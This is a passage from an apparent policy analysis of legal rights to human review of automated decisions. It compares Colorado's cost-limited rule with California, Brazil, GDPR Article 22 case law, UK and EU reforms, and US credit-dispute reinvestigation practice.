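Under the August draft, the reviewer decides which kind of review could change the outcome and then, in the lease example, whether that review is commercially reasonable. Somebody must therefore read the request before the company can refuse it because of cost. Whenever feasible, the reviewer must not have made the original decision or work under whoever did. Senior managers must not steer the reviewer, and the company must protect the reviewer from retaliation.

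The department also proposed that automated decision software "may not assist" in the review. The ban is meant to keep the reviewer independent of the software, and research on automation bias gives it some support. But it also rules out tools that make files quicker to read, which are the main way a cost limit could expand the duty. Banning only the display of a recommended outcome to the reviewer might provide most of the same protection at a lower cost.

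The company has 10 days to confirm that it received the request and 45 days to complete the review and respond. Where possible, it must stay the adverse outcome in the meantime. A stay greatly helps a tenant who would otherwise have to move out, but it does little for someone refused a loan, because suspending the refusal does not give her the money. It may also encourage tenants to request review just to gain time, which would raise the request rate even if no more decisions were wrong.

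For every completed review, the company must record the reviewer's identity, authority and training, the times of the review, the evidence available, the result and a written justification. An investigator could use these records to calculate the minutes spent per case and the reversal rate. Seyfarth, a law firm, concluded that the proposed rules would make review "a staffed, documented process".

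The draft is less clear about refusals based on cost. Its record-keeping rule applies when a company conducts a review. A separate rule requires a company that declines a request to give its grounds and explain how to appeal, but it appears under a heading about access to data and correction, so it is uncertain whether it covers a refusal to provide human review. The burden of proof gives a careful company a reason to keep evidence, and the act requires records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance". But a researcher who wanted to count cost-based refusals would need a rule that plainly requires companies to log them.

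### What the companies asked for

SIFMA's *Comments on the Proposed Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) proposed the broadest reading of the limit. SIFMA, which represents more than 350 broker-dealers, investment banks and asset managers, asked the department to let businesses refuse human review where reassessing "certain high-volume decisions", such as credit card denials and rejected job applications, would be commercially unreasonable. In exchange, the company's notice would have to state clearly which criteria led to the refusal.

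There is a decent argument for this trade when the criteria are definite, but it weakens as they become vaguer. If a card issuer rejects everyone with a credit score below 620, and the notice says so, an applicant with a score of 580 learns more from the notice than from a reviewer who confirms that 580 is below 620. If her score is based on incorrect data, she can dispute the data. But a notice that cites "likelihood of repayment" gives her nothing to check, and she has no right to correct a prediction.

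Volume is also a poor measure of whether a review is worthwhile, since mistakes increase with the number of requests. A volume exemption would excuse the largest companies first, although they are best able to employ trained reviewers. None of the seven factors in the August draft mentions volume, though a company could raise it under the capacity factor.

SIFMA also wanted "basic human need" to mean food, shelter, clothing and medical care. It wanted no suggestion that the presumption could apply to lending, where it argued that compulsory human review "cannot be squared with" commercial reasonableness. Taken literally, this would leave the right to human review with almost no effect in lending, even though the act lists financial and lending services by name. More charitably, SIFMA may have objected only to a presumption and been willing to accept a case-by-case test. Its letter partly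 supports this reading, since it welcomes the draft's multi-factor approach. The letter includes no figure for the cost of a review.

SIFMA agreed with the department that the cost limit applies only to human review, so companies must answer requests for access and correction whatever the expense. It also accepted the 10-day and 45-day deadlines. But it argued that the stay exceeds the attorney general's authority, because the legislature gave people a right to request review without telling companies to suspend the decision. The department can reply that reviewing an eviction is of little use after the tenant has left, but the legal objection is serious because the act does not mention a stay.

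The US Chamber of Commerce raised a related concern about the burden of proof. Its *Comment on Colorado ADMT* (Crenshaw, 2026) asked the department to keep the limit as "a meaningful constraint, not merely a burden-shifting device". On this view, the legislature meant companies to refuse some reviews, and requiring specific evidence for each refusal could cost them more than doing the review. A lender that must spend $200 on documents to avoid a $30 review, for example, will do the review. Consumer advocates may welcome that result, but the legislature may not have intended it.

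Crenshaw also thought the independence requirement would be difficult for small businesses and for specialised fields with few qualified reviewers. The Chamber objected to the ban on software assistance, which could make review "extremely costly and slow" for companies with thousands of adverse outcomes. It asked the department to state that employment is not in itself a basic human need. It also criticised a sentence in the draft under which a full reversal "indicates that human review was meaningful", because a review can be just as meaningful when the reviewer examines the file properly and agrees with the software. The Chamber is right, because a company that took reversals as proof of quality could reward reviewers for changing correct decisions.

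The trade groups also argued that limits would serve the people affected. CCIA (2026), which represents computer and communications companies, warned in July that notices and review rights for routine matters would spread staff thinly and leave less time for people with serious complaints. NetChoice, an association of online businesses, argued that too much compulsory human involvement risks "reintroducing the inconsistency that well-designed automated tools reduce". If two reviewers would decide the same loan differently, the right to review partly gives anyone who asks another chance at a lucky outcome. That inconsistency is a stronger reason to train reviewers and compare their decisions than to do without them, since software can also be consistently wrong.

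### The October draft and the hearing

The Colorado Attorney General's office had promised on its rulemaking page, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, to release a revised draft by 23 September. The office issued the draft on 6 October and moved human review to Rule 8.7. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, acknowledged several constructive changes but still found Rule 8.7 more prescriptive than the act. Crenshaw says the act requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision, but this omits part of the statutory definition, such as the duty to consider primary evidence.

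Much of the October argument was about which decisions carry a right to review. The act applies only if the software's output "materially influences" the decision. Rule 6.1 of the October draft presumes material influence if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the outcome was consistent with it. The company can rebut the presumption by showing, among other things, that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information or that the company consistently applied a hard cut-off.

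Crenshaw complained that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation". A trained loan officer who reads the whole file and agrees with the software would trigger it, which in the Chamber's view punishes accuracy and discourages human review. But the officer could rebut the presumption by showing that the review was independent. In practice, this means keeping a record of what the officer read, because without one nobody could tell whether the officer had reviewed the file or just clicked "approve".

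The provision on hard cut-offs may matter more to applicants. A card issuer that refuses everyone below a fixed credit score might be able to show that its software did not materially influence the decision. It would then owe no review and would not need to argue about cost. SIFMA could then get some of the exemption it wanted for high-volume refusals through the definition of a covered decision instead of the escape clause.

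Companies also asked for more time. AFSA (2026), an association of consumer lenders, wrote that lenders could not responsibly build a review function in weeks, and asked for nine to twelve months after the final rules. SIFMA proposed that enforcement begin on 1 January 2028. The department kept the 2027 date, but said in a cover letter, which Crenshaw quotes, that the attorney general would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies came into compliance. Crenshaw objected that this statement binds no one. If the attorney general does follow it, a lender that misjudges in good faith what is commercially reasonable faces little risk of enforcement in the first months. The Chamber's letter suggested that if the department phased in the duties, human review should be among the first.

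At the public hearing on 26 October, business groups from technology, banking and other industries pressed the attorney general to revisit the rules, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. They complained about the timetable and possible conflicts with existing laws.

Consumer groups thought the draft too lenient. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, filed joint comments. They called the proposed rules a positive step but identified provisions that deployers "can use to evade responsibility". EPIC's Kara Williams testified that "many of the draft rules" would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility, so her criticism went beyond the cost limit. According to EPIC (2026), the three groups had asked the department in July to close "some of the loopholes in the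 legislative text". The department can narrow a loophole by defining its terms, as the August draft tried to do, but it cannot delete words that the legislature enacted.

Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, made a more practical argument in a comment summarised in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. A job applicant who learns only that the employer considered "employment information" has nothing to dispute, but she can check the record if she learns that the software recorded four months of relevant experience against a requirement of twelve. More specific reasons could also make review cheaper, because the reviewer would know where to look, although they might lead more people to ask for it.

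Thornhill's summary, published on 15 November, still described the rules as a draft. The attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt final rules, and the right to review begins the same day. Colorado therefore provides evidence of how people argue over a cost-based escape clause, but not of the clause's effects.

The official reports may not supply that evidence later. From January 2028 until the requirement expires in 2030, the attorney general must report to the legislature each year on enforcement, including how many cases the office filed and how many companies failed to fix a violation in time. The reports don't have to include how many people requested human review, how many were refused because of cost, or how many won. If human review declined in Colorado, the annual report could still show no enforcement cases, and a reader could not tell whether companies were complying or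 nobody was checking.

### California's rules without a cost clause

California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, but they handle human review differently. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compares the two states in *A view from DC*, written for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A California business that uses automated software for a significant decision must generally either let people opt out and have their case decided by another process, or let them appeal to a human with authority to overturn the decision. Exceptions include some hiring and admissions software that works as intended without unlawful discrimination.

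The appeal has no limit like "commercially reasonable", but costs still influence what a business does. The rules cover only software that replaces human decision-making, so a business can avoid them by involving a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Businesses with annual revenue below about $28 million are also not covered, unless they handle or sell enough personal data to meet the other thresholds in the state's privacy law.

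Suppose a lender receives 30,000 applications and refuses 10,000. If 2 per cent of the refused applicants appeal, reviewers must read 200 files. To use the human involvement exemption for its whole process, the lender would need a person to properly consider all 30,000 applications. Appeals would cost an honest lender far less, so the exemption should not tempt it much. A less honest lender might be tempted to have someone approve 30,000 outputs at a few seconds each and call that involvement. This would fail California's test, but a regulator would have to look beyond the lender's written procedures to find out.

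Colorado covers more decisions than California, because its act can apply to software that only guides or assists a human and has no general exemption for small companies. But Colorado limits the resulting right by cost, while California's right is firmer. Neither state had produced results by the end of November 2026. From January 2027 it will be possible to compare them, ideally by looking at the same lender's customers in both states.

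### How Brazil lost its human reviewer

Brazil removed the right to a human reviewer altogether on grounds of cost. Article 20 of its August 2018 general data protection law gave people a right to request review "by a natural person" of decisions based solely on automated processing. In December 2018, President Michel Temer deleted those words through a provisional measure, a decree that takes effect immediately but needs Congress's approval to become permanent.

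When Congress turned the measure into Law 13,853 of 2019, it added a paragraph restoring the requirement that a person review automated decisions. The national data protection authority would regulate this requirement, taking account of an organisation's nature and size or the volume of its data processing. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the paragraph in July 2019, and Congress let the veto stand. When the law took effect in September 2020, people could still request a review, but nothing in Article 20 required a person to carry it out.

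In his veto message, Bolsonaro argued that human review of every solely automated decision would be against the public interest. He said it would make the business models of many companies, especially start-ups, unworkable. He also said it would interfere with credit risk analysis and so reduce the supply of consumer credit, affecting loan prices, inflation and monetary policy.

The paragraph he vetoed would have let the authority set lighter duties for start-ups. In his veto message, he nevertheless treated it as a duty to review "any and every" automated decision, and he gave no estimate of what the reviews would have cost. A defender of the veto could answer that the authority did not yet function and that companies could not plan around unwritten rules. Even so, the episode counts against the idea that including an escape clause is enough to get a right to human review enacted, because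 Congress included one and the president rejected the right anyway. It also shows that politicians can eliminate human review over cost by removing it from the law itself, without relying on an escape clause.

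## What happened to human review under Article 22 of the GDPR, which has no cost clause of its own?

Article 22 of the GDPR helps test whether cost-based escape clauses cause human review to decline, because its right to human intervention has no cost limit. It has applied across the EU since May 2018. If organisations have avoided review anyway, deleting "commercially reasonable" from a law like Colorado's would not be enough to protect human review.

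The GDPR's drafters did include a cost limit in Article 25, which requires companies to build data protection into their systems, taking into account "the cost of implementation".

### A ban with three exceptions

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a ban, so a company can break it even if nobody objects. There are three exceptions:

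- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards
- the person has given explicit consent

When a company relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) requires it to let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

A hypothetical employer receives 10,000 applications and will interview 100 people. Reading every application for six minutes would take 1,000 hours. If software rejects 9,900 people, 2 per cent of them ask for review, and each review takes twenty minutes, the reviews would take 66 hours, but this arrangement is lawful only under an exception to Article 22. Having a manager glance at all 10,000 results for five seconds each would take the least time, about 14 hours, and would look like human review in the employer's written procedures.

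### When volume makes automation "necessary"

Cost can still be a reason to automate decisions under the contract exception, depending on what "necessary" means. In their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, Europe's data protection regulators wrote that automation is not necessary if an effective and less intrusive method exists. But they accepted that a large quantity of data can make routine human involvement impractical.

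The regulators' example is a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications. They wrote that automated decision-making may be necessary to draw up a shortlist if the employer cannot practically identify suitable candidates without first using fully automated means to remove irrelevant applications. The example is odd, because the GDPR's own preamble lists online recruitment without human intervention as something people should be protected from.

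This reading works much like a feasibility limit on prior review. It is narrower than "commercially reasonable", since the employer must show that volume makes human sifting impractical and that nothing less intrusive would work. A few factual eligibility questions, for example, might remove most unsuitable applicants. However, the employer partly controls the volume. Once automated sifting costs almost nothing, the employer can advertise more widely and accept one-click applications, then cite the number of applications as proof that people could not read them all.

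Article 22(3) still applies. An employer that receives 10,000 applications can be excused from having a person read them all in advance, but it must still have a person review a rejection when the applicant asks.

### A reviewer who changes nothing

The other way to escape Article 22 is to add a person to the process, so that the decision is no longer "solely" automated. The regulators anticipated this and wrote that a company "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement" and that oversight must be more than a token gesture.

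The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this principle to the ride-hailing company Uber in April 2023. Uber had deactivated the accounts of several drivers in Britain and Portugal after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said that specialist staff in Kraków had examined the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court disagreed, because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the staff had, or that anyone had spoken to the drivers before their accounts were deactivated. The judges considered the human involvement little more than symbolic. In parallel litigation against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the Amsterdam courts found that software alone had decided to deduct money from drivers' earnings.

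The practical effect was modest. The court ordered Uber to explain the decisions to the drivers, and another Amsterdam court later held that Uber owed €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply fully for two of them. Uber still maintained that people had made the decisions. The drivers also needed the support of a union and a campaign group to get these rulings, so the case is little evidence of how often other companies' reviewers are symbolic.

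Companies can also put the human and the software in different firms. The Court of Justice dealt with this arrangement in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) in December 2023. A woman in Germany failed to get a loan after SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit bureau, gave the lender a score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. It told her the score and outlined the method in general terms, but it treated the details as a trade secret and argued that lenders made the decisions.

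The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had observed that banks refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores in almost all cases. Otherwise, there would have been a gap in protection, because only the bureau could explain the score, and it would have owed no explanation since the lender made the decision.

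*SCHUFA* did more than the Amsterdam rulings to narrow this way of avoiding Article 22, because it binds courts throughout the EU and its test is the score's influence rather than who formally signs the decision. The same reasoning could cover a vendor that scores job applicants if employers reject nearly everyone with a low score. But the Court did not specify how much a decision must depend on a score to draw "strongly" on it. The company SCHUFA responded that most of its customers considered the score important but not usually decisive on its own. If that is accurate, many of them may fall outside the judgment, and a regulator would need their decision records to check.

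The ruling also leaves a practical difficulty. If the bureau makes the automated decision, the person's right to human intervention is a right against the bureau, whose staff can correct a score but cannot grant a loan. (Fines on lenders and the separate right to human intervention in EU consumer credit law belong with the evidence on credit.)

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, dealt with the information people need to use the right. A mobile operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but the company might meet the requirement by telling her how different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade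 secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

That judgment should make reviews more productive, much like the specific reasons Kerry Thornhill asked for in Colorado, but it does not require anyone to perform a review. The explanation also costs the company money, but the Court did not make it conditional on being affordable.

Regulators have also acted against companies that offered no human intervention. In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, the Italian arm of the delivery company Glovo, €5 million. The authority found, among other breaches, that Foodinho used automated systems to manage its riders without giving them a proper way to obtain human intervention or contest the results.

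The EU has since gone further for these workers. Its 2024 directive on platform work requires a human to make any decision to suspend or terminate a worker's account, and requires platforms to provide enough staff for effective oversight. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The staffing duty directly addresses the shortage of reviewers, whereas Article 22 leaves staffing to the company.

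### What British employers were doing

The best evidence of ordinary practice comes from recruitment in the UK, which kept the GDPR in its domestic law after leaving the EU. *Meaningful human involvement*, by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data protection regulator, reports on employers that use automated recruitment tools. Most of them thought the tools merely supported decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores and selected candidates by hand. But the evidence they gave the ICO indicated that in practice they were making solely automated decisions.

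Human review fell short mainly for candidates with low scores. Managers looked closely at high-scoring candidates, but the ICO frequently saw evidence that they were unlikely to open the scores or answers of low-scoring ones. In an illustrative example from the ICO, software labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but reads only the green applications and some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button to reject them.

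A single hiring round can therefore contain both real review and rubber-stamping. The real review goes mostly to candidates the software ranks highly, who least need protection from it. An employer that measured only the average time per candidate could miss this. In the invented example, a manager who spends thirty minutes on each of the top 200 candidates and five seconds on each of the other 9,800 averages about 41 seconds per application, even though the rejections get almost no review.

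The ICO's finding cannot support an estimate for all British employers. It is based on what employers told the ICO and on material the regulator examined, but the ICO does not give the number of employers behind "most" or explain how it selected them. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 HR and talent professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 per cent said they automated rejections entirely. That figure is consistent with the ICO's finding, but it comes from a vendor and does not show how many of those employers offered review afterwards.

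There is also no earlier measurement for comparison. Recruiters skimmed and discarded CVs long before they had scoring software, and a rejected applicant in 1995 may have received no more attention than a candidate scored red does now. The evidence shows that human review can be superficial under a rule with no cost clause, but it doesn't show that review used to be better.

With that reservation, the finding supports the view that cost can undermine review even without an escape clause. The employers had not cited expense as a reason to refuse anyone. They had too many applications, and managers spent their time on those where they expected to find someone to hire. Many employers seem to have believed they were complying. The ICO observes that recruitment tools necessarily reduce human involvement, since they are "explicitly designed to reduce human labour".

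Article 22 is an imperfect test because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations another way to avoid its requirements. If they can't argue cost, they may just use that one instead. The absence of a cost clause did matter once someone investigated. The British regulator could tell employers to review every candidate meaningfully or to provide the safeguards for automated decisions. Under Colorado's 2026 act, an employer in the same position could try to show that human review was not commercially reasonable in either case.

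### How the Dutch regulator would test a reviewer

If a nominal reviewer is the main way around Article 22, investigators need to be able to recognise one. In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), proposed tests for this under four headings in a consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention*.

| Heading | What the organisation should examine |
|---|---|
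| Human | Whether reviewers consider all relevant factors, have room to use their own judgement and are competent |
| Technology and design | Whether the interface, the amount and order of the data, and routine encourage reviewers to follow the output |
| Process | When the review takes place, the reviewer's workload and authority, and the support available |
| Governance | How the organisation introduces, trains for, tests and monitors the review |

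Several of the draft's questions are about whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm, whether they can get it if they don't, and whether they can disregard or correct the algorithm's data. In one example, software flags a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, and a reviewer sees that the employee had a dental appointment. A reviewer who saw only the software's attendance figures would have had no basis for disagreeing. The AP warns that the decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers are not free to decide which information is relevant.

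Money can also influence a review that does take place, according to the draft. In another example, an intermediary that handles claims for insurers tells both the algorithm's designers and the human reviewers not to find for policyholders too often. Even if the reviewers are skilled and have plenty of time, these instructions prevent them from deciding independently.

These tests are more useful for designing a process than for proving a breach. The AP says the document is not a checklist, and it lists workload as a factor without saying how many files a reviewer can handle in a day. It also acknowledges that reviewers have biases an algorithm may lack, and that contacting people for more information can burden them. The tests were written mainly for review before a decision, but the AP considers them relevant to intervention after an automated decision as well.

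### The UK drops the general ban

Britain has since changed the rule that its employers were breaking. In June 2025, Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act, which replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles took effect in February 2026.

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", which puts the old guidance against rubber-stamping into the statute. But the Act also removes the general ban, so organisations may now make significant decisions by software alone in most circumstances, with tighter restrictions where they use sensitive data such as health records. Article 22C requires organisations to tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, contest the outcome and obtain human intervention. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

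Parliament thus gave up prior human review as the default but kept review on request, which it did not limit by cost. According to the ICO, employers can either ensure meaningful human involvement in every candidate's case or automate openly and provide the safeguards. The ICO consulted on draft guidance on the new provisions in 2026 and promised separate guidance on recruitment.

The change could help some applicants. Under the old rule, an employer that could not rely on an exception had to choose between spending 1,000 hours reading applications and spending 14 hours on a token review that gave nobody proper consideration. It can now openly let software decide and spend 66 hours properly reviewing the 198 applicants who ask. The benefit depends on rejected applicants knowing that software made the decision and on enough of them asking for a review.

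The Act also helps test why employers exaggerated human involvement. If they did so because of the ban, more of them should now admit that they automate rejections. If they still describe a five-second glance as a human decision, the ban was not the main reason. They are probably trying to avoid notices and requests for review, or have not looked closely at what their managers do.

### The EU's attempt to loosen "necessary"

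The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The proposal would rewrite the first two paragraphs of Article 22 to permit automated decisions under the three existing conditions. Automation could count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". The proposal did not change the right to human intervention in Article 22(3).

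Member states, negotiating through the Council of the EU, initially rejected this. The Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), circulated in February, deleted both the new article and its explanatory recital. In *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, welcomed the deletion but still called for the whole package to be rejected.

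The deletion lasted about two months. In April the presidency restored an amendment to Article 22, as it explained in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). The new version leaves the ban and the three exceptions unchanged. But a recital, which guides interpretation without being an operative rule, would state that an automated decision can be "necessary" even if a human could also take it. The recital remained in June's draft negotiating mandate, published as the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

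| Text | Starting point | Does it matter that a human could have decided? | Human intervention on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR today | Ban with three exceptions | It can count against necessity, though regulators accept that volume may make human sifting impractical | Yes, under the contract and consent exceptions |
| Commission, November 2025 | Permission under three conditions | No, according to the article itself | Unchanged |
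| Council, February 2026 | As today | As today | Unchanged |
| Council, April and June 2026 | Ban with three exceptions | No, according to a recital | Unchanged |
| UK, since February 2026 | Permission for most decisions | The question does not arise for most decisions | Yes, for significant solely automated decisions |

Article 22 still reads as it did in 2018 because the Digital Omnibus has not been adopted. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but talks with the European Parliament cannot start until the Parliament settles its own (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package (GDPR-OMNIBUS, *Data Privacy Ranking*). In March, national leaders asked for agreement on all such packages by the end of 2026,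 which now looks very difficult.

The Commission justified its change on grounds of legal certainty and said that the package was not intended to weaken protection. There is a good argument for the change. A person could, in principle, make almost any decision that software makes about a loan or a job. If that possibility alone meant that automation was not necessary, the contract exception would cover almost nothing, and it is hard to see why legislators would have included it. A company would have to rely on explicit consent instead, which is a weak protection for someone who needs the job. The applicant would keep the right to human intervention under either exception, so reviewers could concentrate on disputed decisions.

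Some supporters of reform think the Council has not done enough. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, complains that it "trims the statute, fattens the recitals" and leaves more of the interpretation to regulators whose "maximalist readings" made reform necessary. The complaint has some force on Article 22, because a company that wants certainty would rather have the Commission's wording in the article than similar wording in a recital, which a regulator or court can read more narrowly.

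EDRi's *Beyond Simplification* argues that turning a ban into a permission weakens a structural safeguard, and that automation could become normal in employment, credit and access to services while human intervention becomes a formality. The Council's version addresses the objection about the ban, at least formally, but not the one about necessity, because a company could satisfy the contract exception more easily even if a human reviewer were available and affordable.

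In recruitment, an employer would probably no longer need tens of thousands of applications to justify automated sifting. One with 500 applicants could argue that the automated sift was necessary even though two managers could have read the files in a week. It would still have to show necessity in some sense, but neither the Commission's text nor the Council's explains what it would have to show once the availability of a human no longer counts against necessity. The recital in the Commission's version also says that a company should choose the less intrusive of several equally effective automated systems, but it does not compare those systems with human review.

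Nobody has produced a public estimate of how many reviews this would eliminate. According to a November 2026 summary by Muna Turki in *Digitaler Omnibus*, the Commission proposed the package without a comprehensive impact assessment, and the European Trade Union Institute concluded in a study that the package would weaken employees' data rights. As with Brazil's veto, politicians are considering reducing human review partly to save companies money, without having measured the savings or the errors reviewers would have caught.

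The package would also make it easier for companies to refuse or charge for requests they consider excessive under Article 12(5), which covers requests for human intervention. The Commission proposed that a company need only show "reasonable grounds to believe" that a request was excessive, instead of proving that it was. The presidency's April text added that any fee must be proportionate and that a company must tell people why it has refused. A rejected applicant's first, well-founded request would still be protected, but an employer that received hundreds of nearly identical requests drafted with the same AI tool might try to refuse them.

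## What has "reasonable" come to mean in credit decisions and credit disputes?

American credit bureaus have had to re-examine disputed records for more than fifty years, compared with the eight years that Article 22 has applied, and courts have long judged whether the bureaus' efforts were reasonable. Under *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, the U.S. Code section that contains the dispute rules of the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970, a bureau must normally finish its "reasonable reinvestigation" of a disputed entry within 30 days. It must correct or delete any entry that is inaccurate or that it cannot verify.

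The original duty did not include the word "reasonable". According to the Federal Trade Commission and Federal Reserve Board's *Report to Congress on the Fair Credit Reporting Act Dispute Process* (2006), courts generally read it into the act, and Congress added it only in 2003. Judges used it to demand more of the bureaus, which could otherwise have argued that even a glance at a file counted as a reinvestigation. A reasonableness test can therefore set a minimum for what a company must do, as well as a limit. In Colorado's 2026 act, "commercially reasonable" sets only a limit, because the legislature defined proper review separately.

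The FCRA also lets a bureau end a reinvestigation if it reasonably determines that the dispute is "frivolous or irrelevant", for example because the person gave too little information to investigate (U.S. Code, 2017). Expense is not a ground for ending a reinvestigation. Lenders have even less room to refuse. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and two neighbouring states, held in 2023 that a lender cannot dismiss a dispute as frivolous once a bureau has forwarded it.

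### One dispute, from complaint to reply

In December 2000, just after Linda Johnson's husband filed for bankruptcy, the bank MBNA told her that she owed about $17,000 on a credit card. Johnson said that the account was his and that she was only permitted to use the card, but the bank said the couple had applied for it together. *Johnson v. MBNA America Bank* (2004), a ruling by the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, describes what happened to her dispute.

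Johnson complained to the three national bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. Each reduced her complaint to an automated form and sent it to MBNA. TransUnion's form recorded her claim that she had never signed for the account, and Experian's recorded her claim that it belonged only to her husband. Equifax's form recorded a different complaint, that she disputed the balance.

MBNA's staff compared the name and address on the forms with those on a computer screen. The screen also showed a code that marked Johnson as the person responsible for the debt, so they told the bureaus they had verified the debt. In effect, they had checked the disputed record against itself, and they testified that they never consulted underlying documents, such as card applications, when they investigated disputes. The bureaus left the debt on her file.

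Bureaus now send these forms through e-OSCAR, an electronic exchange they jointly own. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, described the process in *Key Dimensions and Processes in the U.S. Credit Reporting System* (2012). The consumer, or a bureau employee reading her letter, chose one or two of 29 codes to describe the problem. The bureaus resolved or rejected about 15 per cent of disputes themselves and forwarded the rest to lenders. The form had room for 255 characters of explanation, but the bureaus added text to only 26 per cent of forms and generally did not pass on documents. An employee of the lender then usually checked the lender's electronic records and chose one of four replies: the entry was accurate, or the bureau should change it, delete it, or delete it because of fraud.

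Suppose the woman who was refused a loan over a repaid debt had mailed in a bank statement showing her last payment. The lender that reported the debt would probably have received a code marking the entry as disputed, without the statement that proved she had repaid it.

In the bureaus' defence, TransUnion told the Federal Trade Commission and Federal Reserve Board that most disputes came with no specific information or documents, and most lenders said that what they received was usually enough. Some consumers also dispute valid debts, sometimes on the advice of credit repair firms, hoping the lender will not reply. But some lenders reported that 30 to 40 per cent of disputes arrived with a catch-all code such as "other". This made the disputes slow and costly to investigate, so the codes saved the bureaus money partly by moving work to the lenders.

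### Volumes, minutes and outcomes

Dispute volumes are hard to compare over time because the sources count different things. In 2003, 12.5 million of the reports bureaus sent to consumers led to a reinvestigation. Consumers disputed 47 to 53 million items in 2007 and 32 to 38 million in 2011, when they were applying for less credit. The 2011 items came from about 8 million contacts with the bureaus. The CFPB's *In the Matter of Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC* (2025) put Equifax's volume at about 765,000 disputes a month, or 9.2 million a year. That is more than all three bureaus received in 2011 if the figure counts contacts, but less than a third of their 2011 total if it counts items.

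The one good figure for staff time in court records comes from the Third Circuit's *Cushman v. Trans Union Corp* (1997). In the mid-1990s, TransUnion paid its clerks $7.50 an hour and expected each to complete ten investigations an hour, which allowed six minutes per dispute at a cost of 75 cents in wages.

Three decades later, the CFPB found that Equifax's process for sending disputes to lenders was "almost entirely automated". In the vast majority of disputes, Equifax accepted the lender's answer without review, even though it sometimes held information that contradicted the answer. By then e-OSCAR could carry consumers' documents, an improvement on 2012, but Equifax's staff did not review most of the documents people submitted online, although company policy required them to. Equifax consented to the CFPB's order without admitting or denying these findings.

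Reviewing 765,000 disputes a month for six minutes each would take 76,500 hours. At an assumed cost of $30 an hour, that comes to about $27.5 million a year. Equifax, with annual revenue of more than $5 billion, could have afforded that. But the CFPB's penalty for failings that went back to October 2017 was $15 million, less than a year of such reviews would have cost.

At first, the outcomes look like evidence against the erosion of human oversight. The table gives the industry's own figures, published by the CFPB and in the 2006 report to Congress.

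| Result of dispute | 2002 | 2004 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender confirmed the entry | 46% | 22% | 22% |
| Lender changed the entry | 27% | 54% | 61% |
| Lender had it deleted | 10.5% | 18% | 13% |
| Bureau deleted it because the lender did not reply in time | 16% | 6% | 4% |

Lenders confirmed about half as many entries in 2011 as in 2002, but this doesn't show that more people were winning their disputes. Many large lenders automatically update an account with its latest balance when they receive a dispute, and the figures count this as a change even if the lender rejected the complaint. The reversal rate could have risen or fallen a lot without appearing in these figures.

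The last row is easier to interpret. A bureau must delete an entry that the lender does not verify in time, so a slow lender loses the dispute by default. In July 2004, lenders using e-OSCAR answered 94 per cent of one bureau's disputes within the month, compared with 82 per cent for lenders using paper. Automation made lenders more punctual, so some consumers no longer won by default. Nobody knows whether this made credit files more accurate, because nobody could tell how many of the deleted entries were correct.

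A poor first investigation can also give a bureau grounds to refuse to investigate again. If someone sends more than two disputes about the same item within 90 days, Equifax's policy presumes the later ones are frivolous unless they contain new information. The rule is sensible for a person who keeps disputing a valid debt, but the CFPB found that Equifax had no effective way to recognise people who were disputing an item again because it had failed to correct a real error.

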